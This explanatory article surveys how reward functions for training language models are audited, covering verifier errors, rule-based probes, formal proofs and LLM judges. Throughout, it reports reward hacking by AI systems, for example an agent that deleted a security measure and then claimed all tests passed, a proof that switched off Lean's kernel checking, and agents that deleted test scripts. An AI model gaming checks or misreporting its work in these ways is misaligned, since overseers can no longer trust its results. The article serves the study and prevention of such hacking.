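# Deterministic and model-based auditing of reward functions, and the regress of models judging models

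## What a reward function is and what an audit of it checks

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more frequent. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training, once a model has learned to predict text, to make the model better at mathematics, programming and long tasks that involve tools. The reward function is the procedure that turns an attempt into a numerical score. The algorithm has no other information about the quality of an attempt, so when the reward function gives high scores to bad work, training produces more bad work. Developers therefore audit reward functions by looking for bad attempts that score well and good attempts that don't.

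### The training loop

The model in training is the policy. One attempt by the policy at a task, from the prompt to the final output, is a rollout. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, set out the loop that most open reasoning models share. The policy answers one prompt several times over, and the answers differ because the model draws its words partly by chance. A verifier, the part of the reward function that decides whether an output is correct, gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm, usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then measures each rollout against its group:

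advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes updates that each used 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts per prompt. That is about 25,000 rollouts and 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens (word fragments) per update, which is more than anyone reads.

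In an invented task, the policy has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the verifier is a set of tests whose lists all happen to have odd length. Of sixteen rollouts, eight are correct and four crash. The other four sort the list of n numbers and return the element at position n//2 (n divided by two, rounded down), counting from zero. For odd n that element is the median, so these four programs pass every test, even though they return 3 for [1,2,3,4], whose median is 2.5.

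Twelve rollouts now have a reward of 1 and four have 0. The group mean is 0.75, and the formula gives every passing program an advantage of about +0.58 and every crash about −1.73. The wrong programs get the same advantage as the right ones, whereas under sound tests they would have received −1. The problem gets worse once the policy stops producing crashes, because then all sixteen programs pass, every advantage is zero, and nothing in the group moves the policy from the wrong program to the right one.

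### Where the score comes from

The earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, computed rewards with a model instead of tests. People compared pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learned to predict which answer they would prefer, and its prediction served as the reward. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), such a reward model suits almost any task, but it needs human preference data and can be opaque.

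Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that compares a final answer with an answer key or runs the policy's code against tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Tülu 3 training recipe introduced the name, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made the approach popular. The program needs few resources and no human labels, and many researchers assumed that a policy could hardly game it.

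Many tasks have no answer key, though, and for those a model again scores the output, now using a checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the scoring. Each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, some with negative weights. An LLM judge, a language model that scores or classifies an output, gives a yes or a no on each criterion, and the weighted verdicts add up to one score. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends strongly on the quality of the verifier. Many systems combine code checks with model judgments. In Xiaomi's rubrics for office work, code checks database values and file formats while a language model assesses the open-ended content.

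### False positives, false negatives and hacks

A verifier gives a false positive when it rewards a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. In the median group, the tests rewarded four of the eight wrong programs, a false positive rate of one half. Whether an output is wrong depends on what the designer intended. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer also wants valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer that rests on flawed steps is a false positive too.

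Whether a policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors matters more than how often the verifier errs. If errors fall at random, the gap between the average reward for right and for wrong outputs is multiplied by 1 − (false positive rate) − (false negative rate). As long as that factor stays above zero, the policy still learns in the right direction, mostly just more slowly. An exploitable error, a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger, does not average out in this way. The n//2 program earns its reward every time the policy writes it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) calls this kind of error a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task. Such an error doesn't always do damage. Gupta and Joshi report that in that paper's experiment with small models, leaky tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on fresh problems roughly unchanged. False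 negatives can also change what a policy learns. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier rejected every answer in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the designer intended. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) similarly defines it as exploiting flaws in a reward function. This definition ignores motive, so it includes a policy that writes the n//2 program out of carelessness. A hack can also produce a correct output. Xiaomi describes a task that asked for a bug fix in pytest, a Python testing tool, where the policy installed a newer release and copied the fix from it. The copied patch may be correct, in which case the verifier correctly passes it, but the designer wanted the policy to work out a repair from the bug report.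 *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) uses a narrower term, "exploit", for a patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution (also called the gold patch in code tasks). A copied fix can be a hack by Xiaomi's definition without being an exploit by Rajan's, so two audits of the same rollouts can report quite different counts without either being wrong.

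An auditor is any program, model or person that checks the reward function or its verdicts. When an auditor looks for hacks, "positive" changes meaning, because a positive finding is a claim that there is a hack.

| | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Rewards a wrong output: the tests pass the n//2 program | Rejects a correct output: a text comparison fails a right answer of 2.0 because the key has 2 |
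| Auditor looking for hacks | Flags an honest output: it accuses a correct median program | Misses a hack: it clears the n//2 program |

Both of the auditor's errors occur in practice. Rajan had a language model attack coding tasks by writing patches that pass the tests without solving the problem. When the model could not see the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were the reference solution. An auditor who counted only passes would have called those tasks broken. Measuring such mistakes requires rollouts already labeled as honest or hacked. Deshpande and colleagues built a set of 517, of which 249 are honest.

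### What an audit can look at

Before training starts, an auditor has only the reward code and its tests to examine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, lists some fixed requirements for tasks in a command-line terminal. A script with the reference solution must score 1.0 in five attempts out of five, and a script that does nothing must score 0.0 just as reliably. The median-finding task would meet both requirements, since a correct program passes the odd-length tests and an empty one fails them. Reflection AI also used an adversarial agent, a language model instructed to get full marks for an insufficient solution, and discarded every task where it succeeded. That agent might well have found the n//2 program.

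Once rollouts exist, an auditor can check whether a particular rollout deserved its score. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes such a check on a finished model that had passed 500 of 712 trials on a benchmark of terminal tasks. An LLM judge read each passing rollout alongside the task description, the reference solution and the verifier's output. It flagged 24 as hacks, which lowered the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%. Rollouts can also be checked this way during training. At Reflection AI, a judge examined coding submissions that had passed their tests, and any that it classified as a successful hack received zero reward. This prevents the policy from being rewarded for the hacks that the judge catches, but it leaves the tests unchanged.

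The record of a whole training run can reveal faults that no single rollout does. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, audited their run every one to three days, with ten thousand to a hundred thousand sessions in each round. Some checks tested simple invariants, such as whether any session had more than one final result. Others examined the distribution of scores. In one environment, where the task was to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format, 53 of 225 sessions ended at exactly 28.74. A single score of 28.74 would have looked like a middling attempt, but the repetition pointed to a constant answer. The team found that a program that printed "error" for every input earned three quarters of the best honest score. They merged 305 fixes over the run, and their first lesson was "The policy is the most thorough auditor", because many kinds of fault turned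 up in rollouts before anyone saw them in the code. By the time a fault turns up this way, however, the policy has already collected the reward.

### Deterministic and model-based checks

A deterministic check is one whose result follows from a stated rule or an executed program, so that anyone can rerun it and get the same result. Answer-key comparisons and test suites are deterministic checks. A model-based check is one whose result is a language model's verdict. The type depends on the step that produces the result, regardless of who wrote the check. A test written by a language model is a deterministic check once it runs, and an LLM judge is a model-based check even if a person wrote its instructions. In Rajan's audit, a model chooses the inputs, and the result comes from executing code. The model writes a script that calls the changed code on several inputs. Rajan runs the script twice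 on the reference solution, drops any input whose result differs between the two runs, and compares the suspect patch with the reference on the rest.

Even executed tests can give different results from run to run, because they may depend on timing or on the state of the machine. Xiaomi kept only coding tasks whose outcomes stayed the same over eight reruns.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary even at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New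 York City". The answers varied because the server handles requests in batches whose size changes with the load, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. The order slightly affects the result, which occasionally changes which of two nearly equally likely words the model picks. After the engineers rewrote the low-level routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the server ran more slowly.

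People who rent a judge from a provider cannot make that repair or, according to *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), even see the mechanisms at work. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Rerunning the same comparison changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, but the average score moved by only about one point because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found lower rates for two other models at temperature zero, with 2.8% of verdicts flipping for one and 7.9% for the other. Xiaomi dropped LLM judges from its security tasks because of this kind of instability. In those tasks, the policy must trigger a particular software bug, and the reward is a string comparison of the crash's type and location.

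If engineering removed all of this variation, a judge would always return the same verdict on the same input, and it could literally be called deterministic. But readers still couldn't inspect it as they can a stated rule. Anyone who reads "accept if the relative difference is at most 0.0001" can work out which answers will pass before running anything, and can argue that the rule is a bad one. Nobody can derive a judge's verdict from its instructions, because the verdict depends on a very large body of numerical weights that no reader can follow. A repeated answer can also be badly wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports on a model that marked 60 essays several times at temperature zero. Its rankings correlated at about 0.85 with one another and at about 0.1 with the ranking by human markers.

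Deterministic checks can still be wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four verifiers for mathematical answers. One used a relative tolerance of 0.0001, so it accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000. On every run, it accepted off-by-one answers when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected them when it was smaller. Other verifiers in the audit rejected correct answers because of a trailing full stop. Because an error like the first never varies, a policy can learn to exploit it, but an auditor can also reproduce it. Xin could state the exact threshold, explain it, and provide an input that demonstrates the fault.

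### The median program under each kind of check

A rule would catch the n//2 program only if the rule's author had foreseen the problem. For example, a rule that every list task must have a test with an even-length list would reject the test suite before training begins. A rule that searches submissions for copied test answers would miss the program, since it contains none.

Running the program and a reference solution on a few hundred random lists requires less foresight from the auditor. Their outputs differ on lists of even length unless the two middle numbers are equal. For [1,2,3,4], the program returns 3 and the reference returns 2.5. The auditor needs a reference solution and a task statement that defines the median of an even-length list, because some definitions make 3 correct. Python's standard library function median_high, for example, is designed to return 3 here.

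A capable LLM judge reading the median program would very probably notice the even-length case. If it objects and cites [1,2,3,4], anyone can check the objection by running the program on that list, without relying on the judge. If it approves, it provides no such test, so the approval is only as reliable as the judge. Having a second model endorse the first doesn't solve this, because the second model's reliability is also in doubt. The median program can always be run, but an essay, a legal memo or a plan for an experiment offers much less to execute, and a model's approval may be the only practical check on 25,000 rollouts at a time. This raises the question of when an audit may rely on a model's approval.

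## Auditing with fixed rules and test inputs

An auditor can learn a lot about a reward function without using a model as a judge. The simplest audits check only the sizes of the rewards. Others run the verifier on outputs whose correct verdict the auditor already knows, and one recent method tries to prove that no honest solution could pass a task's tests.

### The arithmetic of a reward

Some reward functions have faults that can be found with arithmetic alone. Suppose a designer trains an agent to find the exit of a maze. Reaching the exit adds 1 to the agent's total reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an attempt ends after 500 steps. The maze also contains a pit that ends the attempt, and the agent can reach it in 10 steps. If finding the exit takes all 500 steps, an agent that succeeds every time still finishes with 1 − 500 × 0.01 = −4. An agent that walks into the pit finishes with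 −0.10, so when searches take that long, training will teach the agent to walk into the pit.

Cutting the penalty to 0.001 per step only partly repairs this. The total penalty is now 0.5 for a full search and 0.01 for dying. An agent that finds the exit with probability p receives an average reward of p − 0.5 from searching, which exceeds −0.01 only if p is above 0.49. An untrained agent in a large maze will rarely do that well, so early training still pushes it toward the pit. This threshold applies if every search uses all 500 steps. If successful searches end at step 250 on average, p only has to exceed about 0.39. Even under the harsher penalty, an agent that could reliably reach the exit in fewer than 110 steps would do better to search.

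The program *goodhart*, by the developer audieleon, automates these calculations. It takes a configuration that lists each source of reward, its size, and whether it arrives once or at every step, along with training settings such as the learning rate. It then applies 44 rules and prints findings graded by severity. Given the maze's goal, harsher penalty and step limit, it reports a critical finding that death beats survival. A sample configuration on the project's page has the gentler penalty, the same 500 steps, and a 0.05 chance of finding the goal, far below 0.49. In another example, the boat-racing game CoastRunners, targets reappear after the boat hits them, and the program compares an expected 800 points for circling with 100 for finishing the race.

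Of the 44 rules, 19 concern the reward, 13 the training settings and 4 the design of the network. The other eight only print a warning when a configuration resembles a kind of failure that the program cannot analyze.

audieleon links 24 rules to theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a small program, the kernel, checks step by step. For 13 rules, labeled "verified", the check in the program is a direct instance of the theorem. Seven more are "grounded", which means that the theorem covers the core of the rule and the program adds thresholds and discounting (counting later rewards for less). For the four "motivated" rules, the theorem explains why a problem matters while the check itself is a rule of thumb. A proof therefore stands directly behind fewer than a third of the rules, and it covers only the step from the numbers to the verdict. A person supplies the numbers.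 Lean cannot tell whether the configuration matches the code that computes the reward, or whether 0.05 is a good estimate.

audieleon also lists failures that the rules cannot catch. They include exploits of a faulty physics simulator, reward terms that the designer forgot, and agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as when an agent in the game CoinRun learns to go right instead of going to the coin. The list also includes policies that game a learned reward model, and for language models this is the exclusion that matters most. Their rewards usually come from a test suite, an answer checker or a judge, and the errors of those don't appear in any list of constants. The arithmetic is still useful where a designer adds explicit charges. A fee for every tool call works like the step penalty in the maze, and a policy can avoid it by giving up at once.

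### Fixed probes

An auditor can test a verifier by running it on inputs it might score wrongly. The Python package *rewardprobe* contains 30 deterministic probes in six families. The user supplies a reward function and a file of tasks with their answers. The package uses these to build outputs such as empty strings, neatly formatted wrong answers, and text that might confuse the code that extracts the final answer, then passes each one to the reward function. A run takes under a second on an ordinary processor.

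In the package's sample report, a function gave full marks to an output whose answer field was wrong, because the correct answer appeared in the reasoning above it. A policy that discovered this could fill its reasoning with candidate answers and collect the reward whenever one of them was right. The project also reports faults in reward functions from four well-known training codebases. A function in Hugging Face's Open-R1 has a setting that lets a model hedge by giving several answers. Another function returned 2.0 when the maximum should have been 1, and rejected "42.0" when the answer key had 42. The published list does not separate the findings of the fixed probes from those of two other modes, in which the language model Claude reads the code or writes the test outputs. It is therefore unclear how much the 30 probes would find alone.

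According to *rewardprobe*, a clean result means "we tested these patterns and found nothing." The median-finding task from the previous section could easily get a clean result, because general-purpose probes are unlikely to include a program that fails only on even-length lists.

### Rewriting correct answers

A handful of probes covers only the inputs that somebody thought to write down. Xin generated test inputs in bulk with metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering. The auditor rewrites a reference answer without changing its mathematical meaning, for example by adding a full stop or leaving a fraction unreduced, and the verifier compares the result with the original. Any rejection is a proven false negative, and no person or model has to judge it. The auditor can also change the meaning, for example by adding one to the answer, so that any acceptance is a proven false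 positive. Xin found the checker that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 this way.

Xin applied 43 rewritings to 4,990 reference answers and ran four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on the results, producing 307,420 verdicts. Two of the configurations were settings of the same library, math-verify. The table gives the share of equivalent rewritings that each configuration accepted.

| Checker | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, without synthetic answers | Largest cause of failures |
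|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1% of failures) |
| math-verify, LaTeX setting (the default) | 79.9% | 84.1% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% | No verdict returned (all failures) |
| Text normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |

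The two settings of math-verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged, so two laboratories could use the same library on the same model and publish quite different accuracies. Papers seldom state which setting they used. An earlier report found that about 6% of correct answers failed in a standard evaluation program, and attributed this to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, the notation in which models write formulas. In Xin's audit, however, most of the errors came from spaces, line breaks and full stops, which are easy to fix.

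The cascade never rejected a correct answer that it managed to process. Its 12.7% shortfall came entirely from inputs on which it crashed or timed out. During training, a missing verdict may deprive the policy of reward just as a rejection would, but it needs a different fix. Counting these failures separately also keeps an auditor from crediting a checker with rejecting wrong answers that it could not process.

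Xin invented 2,000 of the reference answers because some forms, such as sets and intervals, are rare in existing datasets. Without these invented answers, the top two checkers swap places and the best rate falls to 88.3%, so the ranking depends partly on the mix of answers. The plain-expression setting is weak with or without them. The scores also depend on human judgment, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is claimed to handle, and someone has to decide what is claimed for each checker. Xin published those decisions so others can dispute them.

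Real models don't produce these rewritings at equal rates, and Xin trained no model, so the percentages don't measure losses in training. But evidence from real outputs points the same way. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based mathematics checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, so nearly everything they accept is correct. Their recall, the share of correct answers they accept, averages 0.86 to 0.93, but falls to between 0.35 and 0.58 on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Rules that compare answers with a key thus fail mostly by being too strict. They withhold reward the policy has earned but seldom give it a loophole to exploit.

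### Corrupting the reference's outputs

Auditors can test for loose graders by giving them deliberately spoiled outputs. Rajan did this with graders from Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark whose tasks end in scientific outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan's script took outputs from the reference solutions and scaled the numbers, added noise, replaced entries with infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined value), shuffled rows, filled columns with a constant, or cut the file short. It made 780 of these mutants for 40 tasks without using a language model, and ran each one through the task's real grader.

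The graders for 35 tasks accepted no output whose error clearly exceeded the task's stated precision. The other five were looser. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the smallest value, so an output whose optimum locations were all NaN earned full reward. The other four accepted outputs that Rajan had scaled or corrupted by more than the stated precision. Rajan repaired four of the five, after which the reference still scored 1 and every listed mutant failed. The unrepaired grader accepts a susceptibility map with all its values multiplied by 1.34. Whether that is a fault depends on how far a legitimate method may underestimate the true values, which a specialist in the field would have to judge.

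A language model instructed to cheat did not find these faults. The one-shot attacks hacked none of the five tasks, and a coding agent given an hour per task scored zero on the four it finished. Rajan attributes this to attackers looking for shortcuts, whereas mutation finds tolerances that are too wide and fields that the grader never reads. But mutation will miss some hacks, because every mutant is a damaged copy of a correct answer. For example, no mutant will resemble a program that stores the tested inputs in a lookup table, a hack that Rajan's attacker found elsewhere.

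The method assumes that a mutated output is wrong and an untouched one is right. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), which also used mutated outputs to test verifiers, checked this assumption. Two annotators judged 200 outputs without seeing the labels, and after they settled their disagreements, their verdicts matched 98% of the labels implied by the mutations. Compared with those verdicts, the verifier wrongly accepted two outputs and wrongly rejected two. Its errors clustered around numerical tolerance and geometric equivalence, where it is hardest to decide what counts as wrong.

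### Proving that a task is broken

Sometimes a task's tests contradict its description, so no honest solution can pass and the policy can earn a reward only by cheating. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) describe an agent that was asked to preserve a security measure that resets a user's session identifier. A corrupted test failed unless the measure was removed, so the agent deleted it and reported that all tests passed.

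*SpecGuard* looks for these contradictions before any agent starts work. One language model reads the task description and the existing code, without access to the tests, and writes the intended behavior as a runnable function in Lean. The same model, in a second role, translates the tests into Lean. In a third role it writes a connector, which feeds each tested input to the specification. Lean's kernel then checks a proof of this statement:

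there is no program f such that f satisfies the specification and f satisfies the tests.

One example comes from Django, a Python framework for websites. According to the issue, a date function should print years with four digits, so year 1 should appear as "0001". The corrupted test expects "001". The generated specification turns the year into text and adds zeros on the left until it has four characters. The connector runs the specification on 1 and gets "0001", which differs from "001", so any program that agrees with the specification must fail the test. The proof is simple because the specification is a runnable function and the test expects a definite value, so Lean only has to compute both and compare them.

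Anyone can rerun the kernel on the finished certificate without trusting the model that wrote it. But models also wrote the two pieces of Lean that the certificate concerns, and the proof does not show that these match the English description and the Python tests, a property the authors call faithfulness. An annotator with professional experience of Lean examined 60 certificates by hand and found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious. In one case, from the plotting library Matplotlib, the connector returned "false" without checking what the test demanded. Lean accepted the proof, and the task really was broken, but the certificate would have been the same whatever the test had demanded.

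Biyani and Dvijotham tried the method on 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, after corrupting a test in each. Depending on the model, the method certified a conflict in 47.0% to 51.1% of the tasks. The total rose to between 57.0% and 72.8% when they included conflicts that appeared when the specification ran but that the method did not fully prove. On the same tasks with their original tests, the method reported a conflict in 3.4% to 12.0%.

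The paper's headline result is that *SpecGuard*'s miss rate is nearly five times lower than an LLM judge's, but the two flagged similar shares of the broken tasks. Using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge flagged 60.2% and *SpecGuard* 57.0%, and the judge raised fewer false alarms (2.3% against 6.0%). The miss rates differ because the judge declared all the remaining broken tasks sound (39.8%), while *SpecGuard* declared 8.1% sound and returned "inconclusive" for 34.9%. An auditor who sends the inconclusive cases to a person will catch far more broken tasks, but will also withhold about 24% of the good ones.

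Of 22 test conflicts that arose naturally in public projects, the method certified eight, detected one more by execution, missed one and was inconclusive on twelve. The check on a finished certificate is deterministic, but the method's output varies from run to run because models write the Lean code. Three runs over the same 349 tasks certified 50.4%, 49.6% and 53.3%.

A task can be broken without containing a conflict. The tests of the median-finding task agree with its description, and a correct program passes them all. No certificate of conflict therefore exists, and the n//2 program still receives its reward.

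### Two limits in principle

A theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 shows how much it would take for a better set of rules to guarantee that a reward function is safe to optimize. They compare two reward functions, which can stand for the one the designer intends and the one the designer wrote. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the reward functions rank in opposite orders. In the median-finding task, suppose policy A writes a correct program 90% of the time and a program that crashes the rest of the time, while policy B always writes the n//2 program. The intended reward averages 0.9 for A and 0 for B, but the tests give A 0.9 and B 1, so the pair is hackable.

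The theorem applies when there are finitely many situations and actions, the reward depends only on the current situation and action, and the set of policies contains an open set, which means, roughly, some policy together with every sufficiently small variation on it. The set of all policies meets this last condition, and so does the set of all nearly optimal ones. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same average, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Under these conditions, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable are equivalent. If neither reward is trivial, a written reward that never contradicts the intended one must therefore rank every pair of policies the same way.

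The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. These counts make each policy a point in a space with many dimensions, and each reward function defines a direction of improvement in that space. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. When the set of policies has volume around a point, it contains such a step, and the two reward functions rank the policies at its ends in opposite orders.

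Skalse and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result for finite sets of policies. For any reward function, there is a non-trivial one that never contradicts it but is not equivalent to it. For example, the second function may give equal value to two policies that the first ranks differently. The published version omitted a condition that its proof relied on. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a second reward can only agree with the first, contradict it or be trivial. audieleon encountered the smallest such case when formalizing the theorem in Lean, a set of two policies, whose visit counts always lie on a line.

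The theorem rules out a general certificate that a convenient proxy never contradicts the intended reward. To certify this, an auditor would have to show that the two rewards are equivalent, which requires the intended reward in written form, and a designer who had that could train on it directly. The theorem does not imply that every reward function will be hacked, because its definition counts any disagreement between the two rewards over which of two policies is better, however small, even if training would never reach those policies. It also may not apply to a particular language model. A model has a fixed number of weights, far fewer than the number of texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can represent form a thin slice of all possible policies and need not contain the open set that the theorem requires.

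The other limit comes from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Returns the median of every list" is a property that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a checker could always decide it correctly. For any program P, someone could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then returns the median of its list. The new program returns the median exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to decide whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can do that.

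Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and it allows a checker that errs only on one side, for example by rejecting everything it cannot prove correct. A test suite avoids the theorem by answering a smaller question. An auditor can always find out whether a program returns the right value on 300 given lists within ten seconds by running it. The n//2 program passes this test if all 300 lists have odd length, even though it is not correct for every list. Replacing the rules with a language model does not escape the theorem, because a language model on a computer is also a program.

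### Rules in practice

Despite both theorems, these methods are still worth using first. They need few resources, and Xin's audit ran without graphics processors. A developer can set *goodhart* or *rewardprobe* to run automatically after every code change and block the change if there is a critical finding. Because the rules are open to inspection and give the same result every time, a designer can dispute a finding, and a fault cannot return unnoticed after it is fixed.

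A policy also cannot persuade a fixed rule. Gupta and Joshi describe LLM judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A comparison with an answer key avoids this weakness because it does not interpret the text. A policy may still tamper with the rule, however. Rajan found a task in which a submitted Lean proof passed after switching off the kernel's own checking. Protecting the checker requires keeping it out of the policy's reach, which is an ordinary computer security problem.

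The more serious weakness is that a fixed rule tests only what its author thought to test, so the policy can be rewarded for exploiting whatever the author left out. Gupta and Joshi report on a benchmark of logic puzzles in which a model should infer a general rule from examples. The checker worked as designed, but it tested only the labels that the model's rule predicted. After training, one model listed the labels instead of inferring a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

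For much of what people ask language models to do, nobody knows how to write a rule that judges the result. A program can confirm that a legal memo has the right length and that the cases it cites exist, but it cannot tell whether those cases support the argument. A reward based only on length and real citations would therefore not favor memos whose cases do. A reference solution doesn't help much either, because two good memos on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common. A person or a model has to read the memo to judge its argument.

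## Using a language model as the auditor

A language model can read a legal memo, a test suite, a patch or the transcript of a rollout. Auditors use models in four main roles. An attacker writes outputs meant to score well without solving the task. A reader looks for faults in the reward code and the task description. A test writer drafts new tests to close known gaps. A judge gives a verdict on a rollout or on another model's work.

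### Proposing and deciding

If an attacker submits the n//2 program for the median-finding task, the auditor can run it and see that the tests have a gap. This would be equally good evidence if a random text generator had written the program. A judge's approval of the same program, by contrast, is not something the auditor can run.

A language model has to be trusted when it decides a result, but not when it only proposes something that a program then checks. Most audits use models in both ways, often with the same model in several roles, so it helps to check whether each published number came from running a program or from a model's judgment.

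| Role | What the model produces | What execution can settle | What still rests on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A cheating solution | Whether it passes the tests and behaves differently from the reference | Whether there are exploits it failed to find |
| Reader | A suspected fault in the tests | Whether some concrete solution triggers the fault | Everything it read and did not flag |
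| Test writer | A new test | Whether the test passes on the reference and fails on the exploit | Whether the test rejects other correct solutions |
| Judge | A verdict | Only the parts that a program can test, such as "this input breaks it" | The rest of the verdict |

The last column also has entries for the proposing roles, because a proposer that finds nothing is in effect giving a verdict. Running a single example can show that a task has an exploit, but showing that it has none means ruling out every program anyone could write. If an audit lists a task as clean because its attacker failed, that result depends on the attacker's skill.

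This reliance remains even in a careful design. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training agents, by two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models read the tests and flag any assertion that might reject a correct patch. For each flagged assertion, a coding agent built on each model writes a witness, a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference in the flagged detail, and runs the tests on it. If the tests reject the witness, it serves as a concrete example of the fault. The audit found such faults in 1,091 tasks, nearly half of those audited. However, if neither model flagged an assertion, the audit accepted it without running any code.

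### What a model adds

Fixed rules detect the faults their writers foresaw, and an attacking model can find others. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three models attack 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks. They told the models to look for ways to satisfy the verifier without solving the task, and did not show them the verifier's code. On a task that asked for a working virtual display, the models got full marks in three unrelated ways, by faking the installed software, the running process, or the program that reports the display's settings. A rule that looks for edited test files would have missed all three.

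The attackers passed a verifier 4,848 times. Some of those passes were honest solutions, so an LLM judge read each one and classed 75% as hacks. The hacks covered 409 tasks, 22% of the total. Execution determined the passes, but the 22% depends on the judge. People checked the first 49 tasks where the judge had reported a hack and agreed with it every time. They did not check the passes it had called honest, so there is little evidence about hacks the judge missed.

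Models can also take a task's purpose into account. Some programs solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess for large ones, because the guess is usually right. Such a program doesn't copy answers or change the test files, but a reader who knows the task's purpose can see that it doesn't try to solve the general problem. For work that no program can grade, such as the legal memo, a judge that is right most of the time may still be the best check available.

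### How well judges spot hacks

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of catching hacks on the same submissions. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with tests that an agent could edit or copy answers from. The first method ran held-out tests (30% of each problem's tests, up to ten), on the theory that a hack would pass the visible tests but fail these. The second flagged any change to the test files. The third asked an LLM judge to read the problem and the final program. People then reviewed the submissions that any method had flagged.

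The held-out tests made errors in both directions. A few honest programs looked like hacks because they failed one hidden test, either by running too slowly or by missing an edge case. Three programs from Claude Code relied on a shortcut but passed every test, because the problem's tests covered too little. Monitoring the test files mostly flagged cases where Google's Gemini deleted the test script after a correct solution had passed.

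The judge, GPT-5, did best. Across 308 submissions from two agents, which contained about a dozen hacks, it missed two known hacks and wrongly flagged three submissions. Both misses came from a problem with a faulty test, which the judge could not see. But the reviewers had read only the flagged submissions and a sample of the others, so there may be more misses, and a dozen hacks are too few to rank good judges against each other. The results also depend heavily on how the judge's prompt defines a hack. GPT-5 classed 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs as outright hacks. Including programs that rely on a shortcut raised the figure to 25.3%.

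Deshpande and colleagues used harder material. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 rollouts, which are conversations of about 26 turns between a user and a coding agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of hack, with instructions to make each hack subtle and realistic. It also wrote honest rollouts designed to look suspicious. Three software engineers reviewed the results and kept about 81%.

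The study tested six models, all current in January 2026, in two settings. A judge sees one rollout in the isolated setting and a cluster of up to ten in the contrastive setting, where it can compare them much as GRPO compares the rollouts in a group. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% in the isolated setting and 63% in the contrastive setting.

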